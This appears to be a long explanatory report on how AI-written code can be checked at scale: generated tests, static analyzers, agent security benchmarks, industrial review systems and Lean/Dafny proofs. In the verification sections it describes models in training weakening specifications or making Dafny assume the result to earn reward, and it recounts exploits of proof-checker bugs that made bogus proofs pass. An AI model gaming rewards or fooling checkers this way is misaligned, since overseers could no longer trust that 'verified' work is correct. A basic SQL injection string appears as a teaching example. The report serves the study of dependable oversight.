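More machine time doesn't help if the fuzzing harnesses never reach the new code. The code of mbedtls, an encryption library, grew steadily over 2,247 coverage reports, but the number of lines fuzzing reached barely changed. Someone has to extend the harnesses as a program grows, and agents could do much of that work.

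The running time of mutation testing grows even faster, because a larger program has more places to plant faults and more tests to run. Suppose a program has 1,000 mutants and its tests take ten seconds. Running every test on every mutant takes just under three hours. If both numbers grow tenfold, it takes about 12 days. Tools can reduce this by running only the tests that reach the line with the planted fault, and Google reduces it further by planting faults only in recently changed code.

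Machine time is getting cheaper, but the human time needed depends more on how many reports there are to sort. Naziri and colleagues filed 180 reports after testing 742 features, or about one for every four features. If each report takes ten minutes to sort, that is about two and a half minutes of human time per feature, not counting the candidates that a model discarded. A program with ten times as many features would produce roughly ten times as many reports. If the number of features grows in proportion to task length, total human checking time would grow with it, though it could stay flat per hour of delegated work.

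## How many security flaws in AI-written code do static analyzers catch?

Generated tests are good at finding crashes and wrong results, but many security flaws cause neither in ordinary use. A program can do everything its users ask and still let an attacker read their data. Static analyzers read code without running it. They need no test inputs and cost little to run, which is why many companies routinely use them to look for such flaws.

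### Following an attacker's input

Suppose an agent builds a page where a shop's customers type an order number to see the order. The code appends what the customer types to the database query `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE number =`. Typing `1042` returns order 1042, but an attacker who types `1042 OR 1=1` gets every order in the shop, because 1=1 is always true. Programmers call this SQL injection because the database runs part of the attacker's text as SQL, the language of the query, instead of treating it all as data.

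An analyzer can find this flaw with taint analysis. It has a list of sources, which are functions that bring in data from outside, and a list of sinks, which are functions that can do damage if an outsider controls their input. Here the source is the function that reads the web form, and the sink is the one that runs the query. The analyzer marks the order number as untrusted when it enters the program, follows it through each assignment and function call, and reports a flaw if it reaches the sink. A third list contains sanitizers, which are functions that make data safe, such as one that rejects anything except digits. The analyzer removes the mark from data that goes through a sanitizer.

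Popular analyzers examine code at different depths, according to *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire et al., 2026). Bandit parses Python code and checks it for risky constructs. Semgrep matches code in many languages against a library of patterns. CodeQL turns the code into a database and can follow data across functions, which takes longer. A simple pattern might flag every database query that a program assembles from pieces, even when every piece is fixed text that no attacker can change.

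Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no analyzer can correctly decide, for every program, whether an attacker's input can reach a dangerous call. An analyzer that always gives an answer must miss some real flaws, raise some false alarms, or both. For example, if the agent writes its own function to clean up order numbers, the analyzer may fail to determine whether that function is safe. It could then miss a real flaw by trusting the function or raise a false alarm by ignoring it.

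### How often is AI-written code insecure?

In one of the first estimates, published in 2022, Pearce and colleagues found that about 40% of the code GitHub Copilot wrote in security-sensitive situations was vulnerable. At the time, Copilot was completing short pieces of code. Newer benchmarks have agents write whole features, and score whether the code works separately from whether it is secure.

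In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built one of these benchmarks, SusVibes, from features in which a human developer had left a vulnerability and later fixed it. They removed each feature and asked agents to write it again from a description that didn't mention security. One set of tests checks that the feature works, and another checks for the old vulnerability. The agent with the most working solutions, which used Claude 4 Sonnet, completed 57.0% of the tasks, but only 11.8% securely. Endor Labs, which sells security tools for coding agents, reran the test on newer models up to May 2026 for its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*. GPT-5.5 in the Cursor editor did best, completing 84.9% of the tasks, 24.0% securely. Claude Opus 4.6 in the same editor completed as many tasks, but only 11.2% securely.

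*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge et al., 2026) found much the same on 450 tasks in seven languages. Six agents completed between 73.6% and 91.3% of the tasks, but even the most secure, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure for only 25.1%. Adding one sentence asking for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's figure from 24.7% to 46.2%, so part of the problem is that the models don't apply their security knowledge unless asked.

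The SusVibes tasks are unusually hard, since a human developer had got each of them wrong at least once. Agents do better on other tasks. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 produced working and secure code 86.7% of the time on 48 tasks. Results fall in between on BaxBench, which tests AI-written web application backends by attacking them with real exploits. In one run in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), 17 of 26 working backends withstood every exploit.

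Even a low rate of flaws adds up over a long task. In the 48-task experiment, about 8% of the working programs were insecure. If each feature of an application independently carried that risk, 91% of applications with 29 features would have at least one flaw. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) found a vulnerability in 91.0% of the deployed applications it examined, but the match is a coincidence.

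The risks aren't independent, because agents copy flaws from nearby code. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 tasks in real C and C++ projects. Each task had two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the vulnerability in 91.0% of attempts when that code was secure and in 42.0% when it was insecure. All five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, did worse with insecure code. On a long task, much of the surrounding code is the agent's own earlier work, so an early flaw could spread in the same way.

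### Catch rates on known flaws

Measuring an analyzer's catch rate requires flaws confirmed by other means, such as a published fix, a working exploit or human judgment. In 2018, Habib and Pradel ran three analyzers on Java programs with known bugs of all kinds, not just security flaws. Together, the analyzers found 4.5% of the bugs. *How Often Do Single-Statement Bugs Occur?* (2019) found that SpotBugs, one of the three, caught about 12% of a set of one-line bugs, but only with a setting that also produced more than 200 million reports.

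Analyzers built for security do somewhat better on security flaws. In *QLCoder* (2025), CodeQL found 20.0% of 130 published vulnerabilities. Its average precision was 0.055, so about one report in 18 concerned the target vulnerability.

A catch rate means little unless we also know how often the analyzer flags sound code, since an analyzer that flagged every program would catch every flaw. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026) compares the two rates for C and C++ code from before and after security fixes. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) uses AI-written samples labeled by people. Lunghi and colleagues used three benchmarks of AI-written Python, and the table gives their results for the model DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. For the AI-written code, the last column is calculated from the published precision and catch rates.

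| Code | Analyzer | Flawed code flagged | Sound code flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and C++ before and after fixes (*Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*) | Semgrep | 46.5% | 47.9% |
| AI-written samples with human labels (*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*) | Semgrep | 54% | 31% |
| The same samples | CodeQL | 34% | 11% |
| BaxBench (Lunghi and colleagues) | Semgrep and Bandit | 32% | 36% |
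| SecEvalPlus (Lunghi and colleagues) | Semgrep and Bandit | 4% | 2% |
| RiskyPy (Lunghi and colleagues) | Semgrep and Bandit | 94% | 86% |

The 94% overstates how well the analyzers detect flaws, because RiskyPy contains only tasks whose solutions tend to trigger them, and they flagged nearly as large a share of the sound code. On BaxBench, flagged programs were slightly less likely to be exploitable than unflagged ones. Of the working programs, 41% were exploitable, and repairing every flaw in the flagged ones would have lowered that share to 28%.

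These tools miss almost all flaws of some kinds. *Broken by Default* (2026) collected 90 flaws in AI-written code that a mathematical solver had proved to exist. Semgrep and Bandit flagged two of the 90, both because the code also contained a different risky function, and CodeQL flagged none. The solver is well suited to finding arithmetic errors, such as a length calculation that exceeds the largest number the computer can store. CodeQL's rules for such errors need a traceable path from untrusted input or a known unsafe pattern, so this sample is a worst case for CodeQL.

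Running both Semgrep and CodeQL on the samples with human labels would catch 70% of the flaws if the tools' misses were independent, but only 54% if CodeQL caught nothing that Semgrep missed. The three tools Habib and Pradel tested mostly found different bugs. But in *SecDrift* (2026), Bandit flagged 515 AI-written programs, and Semgrep flagged 363 of those and no others. Bandit and Semgrep have rules for many of the same patterns, so their errors are correlated. A second analyzer can also add false alarms.

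### Flaws with nothing suspicious to find

Suppose the agent fixes the injection flaw on the order page. The analyzer now has nothing to report, but any customer can still type someone else's order number and see that person's address. Security engineers call this broken access control. Every function call on the page is harmless, but the page doesn't check that the order belongs to the customer, and the analyzer has no information that this check is required.

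For the same reason, static analyzers miss flaws in business logic, such as a discount code that works twice, and some flaws in authentication. For example, one solution Zhao and colleagues examined for SusVibes was a password check for Django, a popular web framework. It returned immediately when an account had no usable password, instead of taking as long as a normal check. An attacker could use the difference in timing to work out which usernames exist.

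AI agents that write code have some of the same weaknesses as static analyzers. Wu and colleagues found that agents produced working and secure code in 34.3% of attempts when the risk was a memory error, but in 18.3% for access control and 0.7% for information exposure, where a program reveals data it should withhold. Asking for secure code barely helped with information exposure. Adding a bounds check to prevent a memory error is part of ordinary careful coding, but the rule about who may see what often isn't written down, so it is unavailable to both the agent and the analyzer.

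Analyzers also need new rules for new kinds of software. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) found that established tools caught only 14–25% of known flaws in programs that run AI agents, and added rules for those programs. Analyzers can also miss flaws when they scan each change by itself. An agent on a long task may make dozens of separate changes, and *CrossCommitVuln-Bench* (2026) collects vulnerabilities that arise only from several changes together, so the finished program needs a scan as well.

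### When the analyzer defines the flaws

Many studies of AI-written code measure its security by counting an analyzer's reports. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) ran CodeQL on 7,696 files from public repositories, and *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compared human and AI code using Semgrep. These counts can't show what the analyzer misses. *SecDrift* acknowledges this and describes its "vulnerability rate" as a flag rate.

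People judged 39% of the human-labeled samples vulnerable, while CodeQL flagged 20%, so a study that relied on CodeQL would have reported about half as many vulnerable samples. Semgrep flagged 40%, but only about half of the samples it flagged were vulnerable. Its total was close to the human one because its false alarms roughly offset the vulnerable samples it missed. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code* (2026) reduced such errors by adding its own detection scripts to CodeQL and inspecting every piece of code by hand, which is far more work.

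### Feeding reports back to the model

An agent can also read an analyzer's reports and revise its code until the analyzer reports no more flaws. Lunghi and colleagues tested four ways of doing this on three models. In one, called Steering, the analyzer runs after each new line of code. If it reports a flaw, the system deletes the code from that line onwards, adds the warning to the prompt and lets the model continue.

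On RiskyPy, testing the four methods on three models gave 12 comparisons with unaided writing. All 12 showed a significant rise in working programs with no analyzer warnings, but only two showed a significant rise in programs that were both working and secure according to an independent AI judge. The judge agreed with two human experts more often than the experts agreed with each other. Most of the warnings disappeared without the code getting better overall, as some revisions broke the program and others removed the warning but left the program insecure.

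Steering had its best result with DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the most capable of the three models, where it raised the share of code that was both working and secure from 52.5% to 64.4%. When the same model criticized and revised its own code without an analyzer, the share reached 63.5%. This self-revision used about 18 times as many output tokens as unaided writing, compared with 1.7 times for Steering, so the analyzer's main advantage here was that it required far fewer tokens.

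A false alarm can do more harm when a model acts on it than when a human developer ignores it, because the model's change can break working code. BaxBench requires each program to accept connections from outside its container, and Semgrep has a rule against this. The prompt told the models to ignore advice that conflicted with the task, but they removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, which made the program unreachable for users and attackers alike. With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's programs that were working and secure fell from 38.9% to 28.6%. The share that exploits broke into also fell, from 32.1% to 22.2%, but such a drop can come from programs being unreachable rather than more secure.

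These were small and medium-sized models writing single files without the tools that agents have. Stronger agents that test their own changes may notice when a change made in response to a warning breaks the program, but that wouldn't help with flaws the analyzer never reports.

### Letting a model sort and extend the reports

Language models are more useful for sorting reports. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) studied false alarms at the Chinese technology company Tencent, where inspecting one by hand takes 10 to 20 minutes. Methods that combined a language model with further static analysis removed 94–98% of the false alarms while keeping most of the real bugs. In *LLM-Driven SAST-Genius* (2025), a model cut Semgrep's false alarms from 225 to 20. At ten minutes each, inspecting them would take a little over three hours instead of 37.5.

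A filter can also discard real flaws, a risk that *Trusting the Tool* (2026) points out for general coding agents. The loss was small in *LLM-Driven Adaptive Source-Sink Identification and False Positive Mitigation for Static Analysis* (2025), where adding the filter cut the false-positive rate from 35.7% to 17.5% and lowered the catch rate by less than one percentage point. But filtering can't raise the catch rate, so if CodeQL finds 34% of the flaws, even a perfect filter leaves the rate at 34%.

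To find more flaws, a model has to extend the analyzer. It can do this by reading the project and adding to the lists of sources and sinks, since a standard list won't include functions that the project's own developers wrote. In the same study, this raised the catch rate from 67.5% to 75.4%. IRIS, a system that uses GPT-4 in a similar way, found 28 more vulnerabilities than CodeQL alone.

Models can also write new rules. QLCoder wrote CodeQL queries that detected 53.4% of the published vulnerabilities it was given. This rate isn't comparable with rates for finding unknown vulnerabilities. But such a query could find other copies of the same flaw, which is useful if agents spread flaws through a project.

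Access control depends on the owner's decision about who may see what, which a model can't reliably work out from the code. Once someone has made that decision, an engineer or a model can often turn it into a rule, for example that every page showing an order must first call the function that checks who placed it. The same rule covers ten pages or a thousand, so the human work grows with the number of policies rather than the amount of code.

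## What have Google, Meta and Microsoft learned from checking code at industrial scale?

Google, Meta and Microsoft had more code than people could check thoroughly long before AI wrote any of it. Their engineers normally review each other's changes, but no reviewer can tell by reading a change how it will affect millions of lines elsewhere. The companies built checkers to detect such effects, and kept them practical to run by concentrating on recent changes, checking only some of what they could, and accepting that some faults would get through.

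### Why Google stopped testing every change

Most of Google's code is in one shared codebase, which had about two billion lines by 2017. An engineer who changes a widely used function can break a program they have never heard of. In 2009 Google launched the Test Automation Platform (TAP), which ran every affected test after each change. A test is affected if it depends on a changed file, directly or through other code.

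By 2012 Google was running low on machines to test code changes, according to *Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction* (Kondareddy, Azad and colleagues, 2025). *Taming Google-Scale Continuous Testing* (Memon, Gao and colleagues, 2017) explains that this happened because the cost depended on the number of changes multiplied by the number of tests, and both were growing. If each grows tenfold, the cost grows a hundredfold.

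Google therefore began testing changes in batches. About every 45 minutes at busy times, TAP took a snapshot of the code and ran each affected test once, however many changes had affected it. The computing required then depended mostly on the number of tests. TAP still performed 150 million test runs a day, and developers sometimes waited up to nine hours for results.

When a test fails, TAP must also find which change in the batch broke it. The simplest way is to run the test on the code as it stood halfway through the batch, then repeat this on whichever half contains the fault. At Google's 2017 average of one change a second, a 45-minute batch contains 2,700 changes, and the search takes about 12 runs. Ten times as many changes would add only three or four runs. If a change has broken at least ten sets of tests, Google's software can undo it automatically.

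### Running the tests most likely to fail

Most of these test runs found nothing. Memon and colleagues looked at 5.5 million sets of tests over a month in 2016, and 91% passed at least once and never failed. Only 1.2% detected a developer breaking or fixing something. Another 0.8% were flaky, meaning they could pass or fail on the same code, for example because a server responded slowly. Flaky failures are false alarms, and running the test again often exposes them, but that uses more machine time.

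Google now uses a machine-learning model to predict which tests are about to start failing. The model uses easily collected information, such as how often a test has failed recently and how closely it depends on the changed files, and doesn't read the code itself. About every 20 minutes, TAP runs the quarter of affected tests that the model ranks highest. In Kondareddy and colleagues' evaluation, this detected 85% of the changes that broke something, compared with 56% for a random quarter. The median time to detect a broken test fell from 107 minutes to 37.

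TAP still runs all affected tests in a slower cycle, so if the model misses a fault that the tests can detect, TAP usually finds it later. Google made a similar trade when it added a second type of processor to its data centers. Each time TAP runs a test, it uses at least one type and leaves the remaining combinations until shortly before release. *Taming the Variants* (Henderson, Azad and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this saves about 25% of the machine cost. However, about four more faults a day take over 12 hours to detect.

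### Getting people to act on warnings

Selection saves machine time, but someone also has to spend time reading each warning. The clearest evidence comes from Infer, a static analyzer that Meta uses to find crashes, memory errors and data races. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* reports that the company, then called Facebook, first ran Infer every night on its whole Android codebase. The Infer team assigned 20 to 30 of the reports to developers, who fixed almost none of them, even though the team believed fewer than 20% were false alarms.

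The team then ran the same analysis on each change as it went to review, and developers fixed over 70% of the reported problems. A developer whose change is under review is already thinking about the code, and the warning is usually about something they just did. A report from a nightly run can reach someone who is busy with other work or has never seen the code.

Reports have to arrive quickly for this to work. Infer summarizes what each function does and uses the summary wherever other code calls that function. When code changes, it can keep most of the old summaries. Checking a change takes about 15 minutes on average, while checking some whole apps takes more than an hour. By default, Infer reports only problems that the change introduced, which saves developers from sorting through old ones. Developers had resolved over 100,000 of its reports by the time the article appeared.

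Google also shows its warnings during code review. Its Tricorder platform runs many analyzers, and developers can mark a report as "Not useful". According to Sourcegraph's *Notes on code security at Google*, less than 10% of a new check's reports may be "effective false positives", which developers see but don't act on. A correct warning counts as one if nobody understands it. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) reports that engineers voluntarily fixed thousands of issues flagged by Tricorder each day, before adding the code to the codebase.

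Google's mutation testing follows the same approach. It plants small faults in changed code to check whether the tests detect them. According to *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021), the code's author and reviewer see some of the faults that the tests missed. *Sentinel* (2021) adds that the tool plants at most one fault per line and skips lines that developers consider uninteresting. Developers get a few suggestions for better tests, with no overall mutation score.

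### What the fix rates leave out

A high fix rate shows that developers find the warnings useful, but not how many faults the analyzer misses. A strict limit on false alarms can increase that number, because analyzers often avoid false alarms by not reporting uncertain cases. Facebook's engineers decided not to estimate what share of faults Infer catches, since nobody knows how many undiscovered faults a large codebase contains.

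Meta's Zoncolan looks for security flaws by following untrusted data through more than 100 million lines of code. A full run took less than 30 minutes on a 24-core server. Zoncolan found 43.3% of the known severe security bugs, more than either manual security reviews or outside researchers. The true catch rate is probably lower, because the total leaves out bugs that nobody has found.

Facebook tolerated more false alarms from Zoncolan than from Infer because a missed security flaw can do more damage. To keep false alarms away from most developers, it sent only the most reliable kinds of report straight to the author of a change. Less certain ones went to a security engineer on duty, and the rest went on a list for specialists. The security engineers and specialists still had to sort through these reports, but they could do it faster than most developers.

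### Tests written for a single change

Meta has since used language models to write tests as well. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) describes a system that plants faults in existing code and writes tests to detect them. In trials with Messenger and WhatsApp, engineers accepted 73% of its tests. Meta calls these "hardening" tests, because they pass today and protect the code against future mistakes.

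A "catching" test is meant to expose a fault in a code change as soon as someone submits it. The test passes on the old version of the code and fails on the new one. That failure alone doesn't prove the change is wrong, because many changes are supposed to alter what a program does.

Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, report on two ways of producing such tests. The more successful one works as follows:

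1. A language model infers the purpose of the change from its code, title and summary, and lists ways in which the change could go wrong.
2. The system plants each of those mistakes in the old version of the code.
3. It writes tests that pass on the old version and fail on the versions with planted mistakes.
4. It runs these tests on the new version and keeps any that fail.

Generating tests based on the code change produced at least one failing test for 7.9% of the changes examined, compared with 3.6% for the best method that ignored the change. Language models and hand-written rules then filtered out likely false alarms, cutting the number of failing tests people had to review by about 70%.

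Between mid-September and the end of October 2025, the team contacted 41 engineers about suspicious failures. Eight were real faults, and four of those would have caused serious problems in production. The other 33 were false alarms, but engineers said each took only a few minutes to dismiss. At five minutes each, that is about 20 minutes spent on false alarms for every real fault found. This estimate excludes the time engineers spent examining 600 candidates by hand while developing the filters.

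False alarms took little effort to dismiss because the team described what had changed and asked whether that was intended, rather than asking anyone to debug a test. For example, it might report that an expression used to be true and was now false. This gets around the oracle problem, since whoever wrote a change usually knows the right answer even when it isn't documented. It may work less well when an agent wrote the code, because the person responsible may never have thought about the case.

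The system runs overnight on spare computing capacity, and only on changes that another model rates as risky. Becker and colleagues don't report how many faults it missed, so the eight confirmed faults show that it is useful but not that the other changes were sound.

### Microsoft's search for rarer faults

A company can more easily accept missed faults when it can fix them quickly. Facebook could update its website several times a day, but a fix for its mobile app helped only people who installed the new version. Microsoft had a similar problem with Windows, which runs on customers' computers, so it had good reason to spend more on finding faults before release.

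SAGE, a Microsoft tool for finding security flaws, is a fuzzer that can calculate test inputs an ordinary fuzzer has to find by trial and error. It runs a program on a valid file and records how the file's contents determine each decision the program makes. It then uses a constraint solver, a program that solves systems of logical and arithmetic conditions, to work out a file that would reverse one of those decisions.

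Godefroid, Levin and Molnar reported in *SAGE: Whitebox Fuzzing for Security Testing* (2012) that SAGE had been running continuously on more than 100 machines since 2008. It found about a third of the bugs that file fuzzing found during the development of Windows 7. Microsoft usually ran it last, so its other methods had missed these bugs. But SAGE could explore only a small part of a large program, because 30 independent yes-or-no decisions already allow more than a billion paths.

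The Static Driver Verifier instead checks only whether a driver obeys particular rules for working with Windows, for instance that it must release a lock before trying to acquire it again. Drivers are programs that let Windows use hardware such as printers, and a faulty one can crash the whole computer.

To check that rule, the tool builds a simplified version of the driver that at first tracks little more than whether the driver holds the lock. It then searches this version for a path that breaks the rule. If the real driver could never follow that path, the tool adds the detail that rules it out and searches again. Ball, Bounimova and colleagues reported in *SLAM2* (2010) that under 4% of the resulting alarms were false.

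As with a rule for access control, Microsoft had to write each rule only once to check it on every driver. But a printer driver could obey all the rules and still print the wrong page.

### The load from AI-written code

AI now produces about 75% of Google's new code, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* (2026). Google engineer Adam Bender predicted in a talk at the company's developer conference in May 2026 that existing ways of building software would not survive a tenfold increase in output. He expects such an increase could require 100 or even 1,000 times as many test runs, according to PPC Land's *Google warns the software systems behind your marketing tools may not scale* (2026). The hundredfold figure matches the multiplication that led Google to use batches.

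Bender also doubts that companies can keep requiring every test to pass. If a million tests each have a one-in-a-million chance of failing on correct code, all of them will pass only 37% of the time. Faster releases also make bad changes harder to undo, because engineers release more changes on top of them before noticing the problem.

GitHub, which Microsoft owns and many other companies use to store and test their code, is already experiencing this growth. In October 2025, it began a plan to increase its capacity tenfold. By February 2026, it had decided that it needed to prepare for 30 times its current scale, mainly because of AI agents, according to Neowin's *GitHub pivots to ‘Availability First' as AI agent surge triggers reliability crisis* (2026).

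Meta has published the most detailed figures on human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average change roughly doubled in size within a year and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, so the amount of code per developer about tripled. AI agents accounted for more than 80% of the growth. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

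Meta responded with RADAR, a system that approves some code changes without a human reviewer. A change has to come from an eligible source, get a low score from a model that predicts risk, and pass an AI review and further automatic checks. Many of these changes are routine work by agents, such as removing unused code. By default, only the 5% of human-written changes with the lowest predicted risk qualify. RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and added over 331,000 of them to the codebase.

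Developers later undid RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and RADAR-reviewed changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate. Much of that difference must come from which changes RADAR reviews. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk model flags 10% of all changes and 60% of those that cause incidents. A flagged change would then be about 14 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, even if nobody reviewed either.

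Selective review can keep human work flat only if automation handles a growing share of the code. If output triples, automation has to handle about two-thirds of it for people to read no more than before. If output grows tenfold, that share rises to nine-tenths. Meta has already relaxed RADAR's risk limit for some sources from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Each step like this admits riskier changes, so more faults will get through unless the checkers also improve.

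## Does formal verification make checking independent of task length?

Tests cover only some inputs, and analyzers detect only certain kinds of fault, so faulty code can pass both. Formal verification can cover every input with one proof, and a machine can check that proof however long the program is.

Formal verification involves a specification, a program, a proof that the program meets the specification, and a proof checker. The example below finds the largest number in a list. It is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.

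```
method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
  ensures m in nums
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |nums| ==> nums[k] <= m
{
  m := nums[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < |nums|
    invariant 1 <= i <= |nums|
    invariant m in nums
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> nums[k] <= m
  {
    if nums[i] > m { m := nums[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` and `ensures` lines are the specification. The `requires` line is the precondition, that the list contains at least one number. The `ensures` lines are the postconditions, that the result is in the list and that no number in the list is larger than the result. The loop finds the result by keeping track of the largest number so far.

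The `invariant` lines are the part of the proof that a person or a model has to supply. They state what is true at the start of every pass through the loop. Dafny checks that they hold before the first pass, that each pass preserves them, and that they imply the postconditions once the loop reaches the end of the list. This is a proof by induction, so it covers lists of every length.

Dafny uses an automatic solver for these checks, a large program that people have to trust. Lean, a language for both software and mathematics, instead produces proofs that spell out every step. A small proof checker called the kernel accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic.

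This suggests a way to keep human checking flat. A person reads the specification, AI writes the program and the proof, and a proof checker checks the proof. The physicist Max Tegmark calls this "vericoding" in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. In the example, the person reads three lines, and would read the same three even if the program used a far more complicated method and needed a million lines of proof.

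### A 17-million-line proof

The best demonstration so far is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found with the company's model Claude and released on November 20, 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Reading it at one line a second, day and night, would take more than six months.

The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in one line. It is the conjecture that every zero of the zeta function, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part ½. The zeros are the inputs where the function equals zero, and they are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers.

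The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. The automated part of the checking was quick. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that one independent checker, nanoda, accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Another, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64 threads.

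The checkers settled whether every step follows from the ones before. People still had to confirm three things:

- **The statement.** A proof of some other theorem would have passed just as easily. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Volunteers put it in a separate file, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge's proof ends in exactly that statement.
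- **The definitions.** If Mathlib defined the zeta function wrongly, the theorem would be about a different function. Experts had checked these definitions long before the proof existed.
- **The axioms.** These are the assumptions that Lean accepts without proof, and a dishonest proof could simply add the hypothesis as one of them. Sutherland found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

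None of this work depended on the proof's length. On November 25, a team at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 the length of the original. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the shorter version's theorem statements are identical to the originals, so people had no new statements to vet. Six checkers accepted the shorter version in a five-hour run.

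People could also be sure of the result long before they understood it. Rubinstein's draft explanation for human readers had reached 265 pages by November 22 and still relied on 13 statements it didn't fully prove.

### When the statement is hard to check

The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because mathematicians had agreed on its meaning for over a century. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, shows how a statement can go wrong. It gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive integers a, b and c when n is 3 or more. The Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

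That mistake would do little harm, because it makes the statement false and nobody could prove it. A mistake that made the statement too easy to prove would be more dangerous, because the proof would succeed.

Other statements take far more reading. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. To know what the system proved, someone would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of these definitions carefully, and thought the best evidence for the statement's correctness was that Axiom's system had proved it.

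A proof may also accompany a claim it doesn't establish. Of the 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered those theorems, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might assume it did. The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew had no Lean code.

### Faults in the proof checkers

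Proof checkers can have bugs too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, produced with AI assistance. It exploited a fault in Lean's kernel that let a specially built file prove any statement. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developers as saying they pushed a fix an hour after receiving the report.

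Running a second checker helps, but less so against someone trying to cheat. According to Lean's release notes (2026), nanoda didn't have this fault. However, Kumar showed that a single file could exploit both this fault and an unrelated one in nanoda.

In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described another fault, outside the kernel, that made a bogus proof appear to have been checked. The fault affected the version of Lean that Alpöge used. The Lean and Mathlib communities guarded against such problems by running their checks on an exported copy of the proof, which contained no code that could interfere with the checkers.

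In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains that the safest remedy is a checker with its own proof of correctness, which is why he wrote con-leche. He hadn't yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. Work on the checkers also benefits every later proof, so the work required doesn't grow with the length of any one task.

### Proof effort for software

For most of the history of programming, proving software correct took so much work that hardly anyone did it. A well-known exception is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what all other programs can do). Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, reports that as of 2009, verifying its 8,700 lines of C had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about half a working day and 23 lines of proof for each line of code.

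Kleppmann, a computer scientist, argues that AI will make such proofs cheap enough for ordinary software. A language model's mistakes matter much less in proofs than elsewhere, because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model tries again. He expects that people eventually won't need to read AI-written code, just as programmers don't read the machine code their compilers produce.

Models are already good at writing short programs and proving that they meet a specification. DafnyBench is a collection of human-written Dafny programs with specifications and proofs. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept only the specifications and trained an open model, Qwen3.6-35B, to write the code and proofs. Its success rate on programs held out of training rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. Claude Opus 4.7, a much stronger model to begin with,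 reached 97.6% without this training.

Ma and colleagues gave the model partial credit based on how many of Dafny's verification conditions were satisfied. If only complete proofs are rewarded, the model learns nothing when every attempt fails, and training with that reward reached just 71.0%. They also had to penalize attempts that weakened the specification or made Dafny assume the result, since either would earn the reward without a real proof.

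Whole software projects are harder to verify because each has its own definitions, spread over many files, whereas mathematicians' proofs draw on a shared library. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 500 proofs from real Lean projects. Gemini 3 Pro did best of the general-purpose models, solving 41.0% when it received only the relevant material from the project and 34.8% when it had to find that material itself. The more of the project a proof depended on, the less likely models were to complete it.

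*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, August 2026) tested newer agents on 43 complete projects, such as parts of blockchain protocols and distributed systems. The agents had to write every required function and prove every specification. The best agent finished 27 projects, and all the agents failed on ten. Many of the failures involved properties that depend on several parts of a program. Agents tried to prove each property separately instead of first building up the intermediate results they needed.

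A finished proof may also need more work later, because engineers have to maintain proofs as the code and the verification tools change (*KVerus*, 2026). Agents could do much of that work.

These limits may shrink quickly as models improve. They also don't create false confidence, because the checker won't accept an unfinished proof. False confidence is a risk when a proof succeeds but leaves something out.

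### A verified compression library

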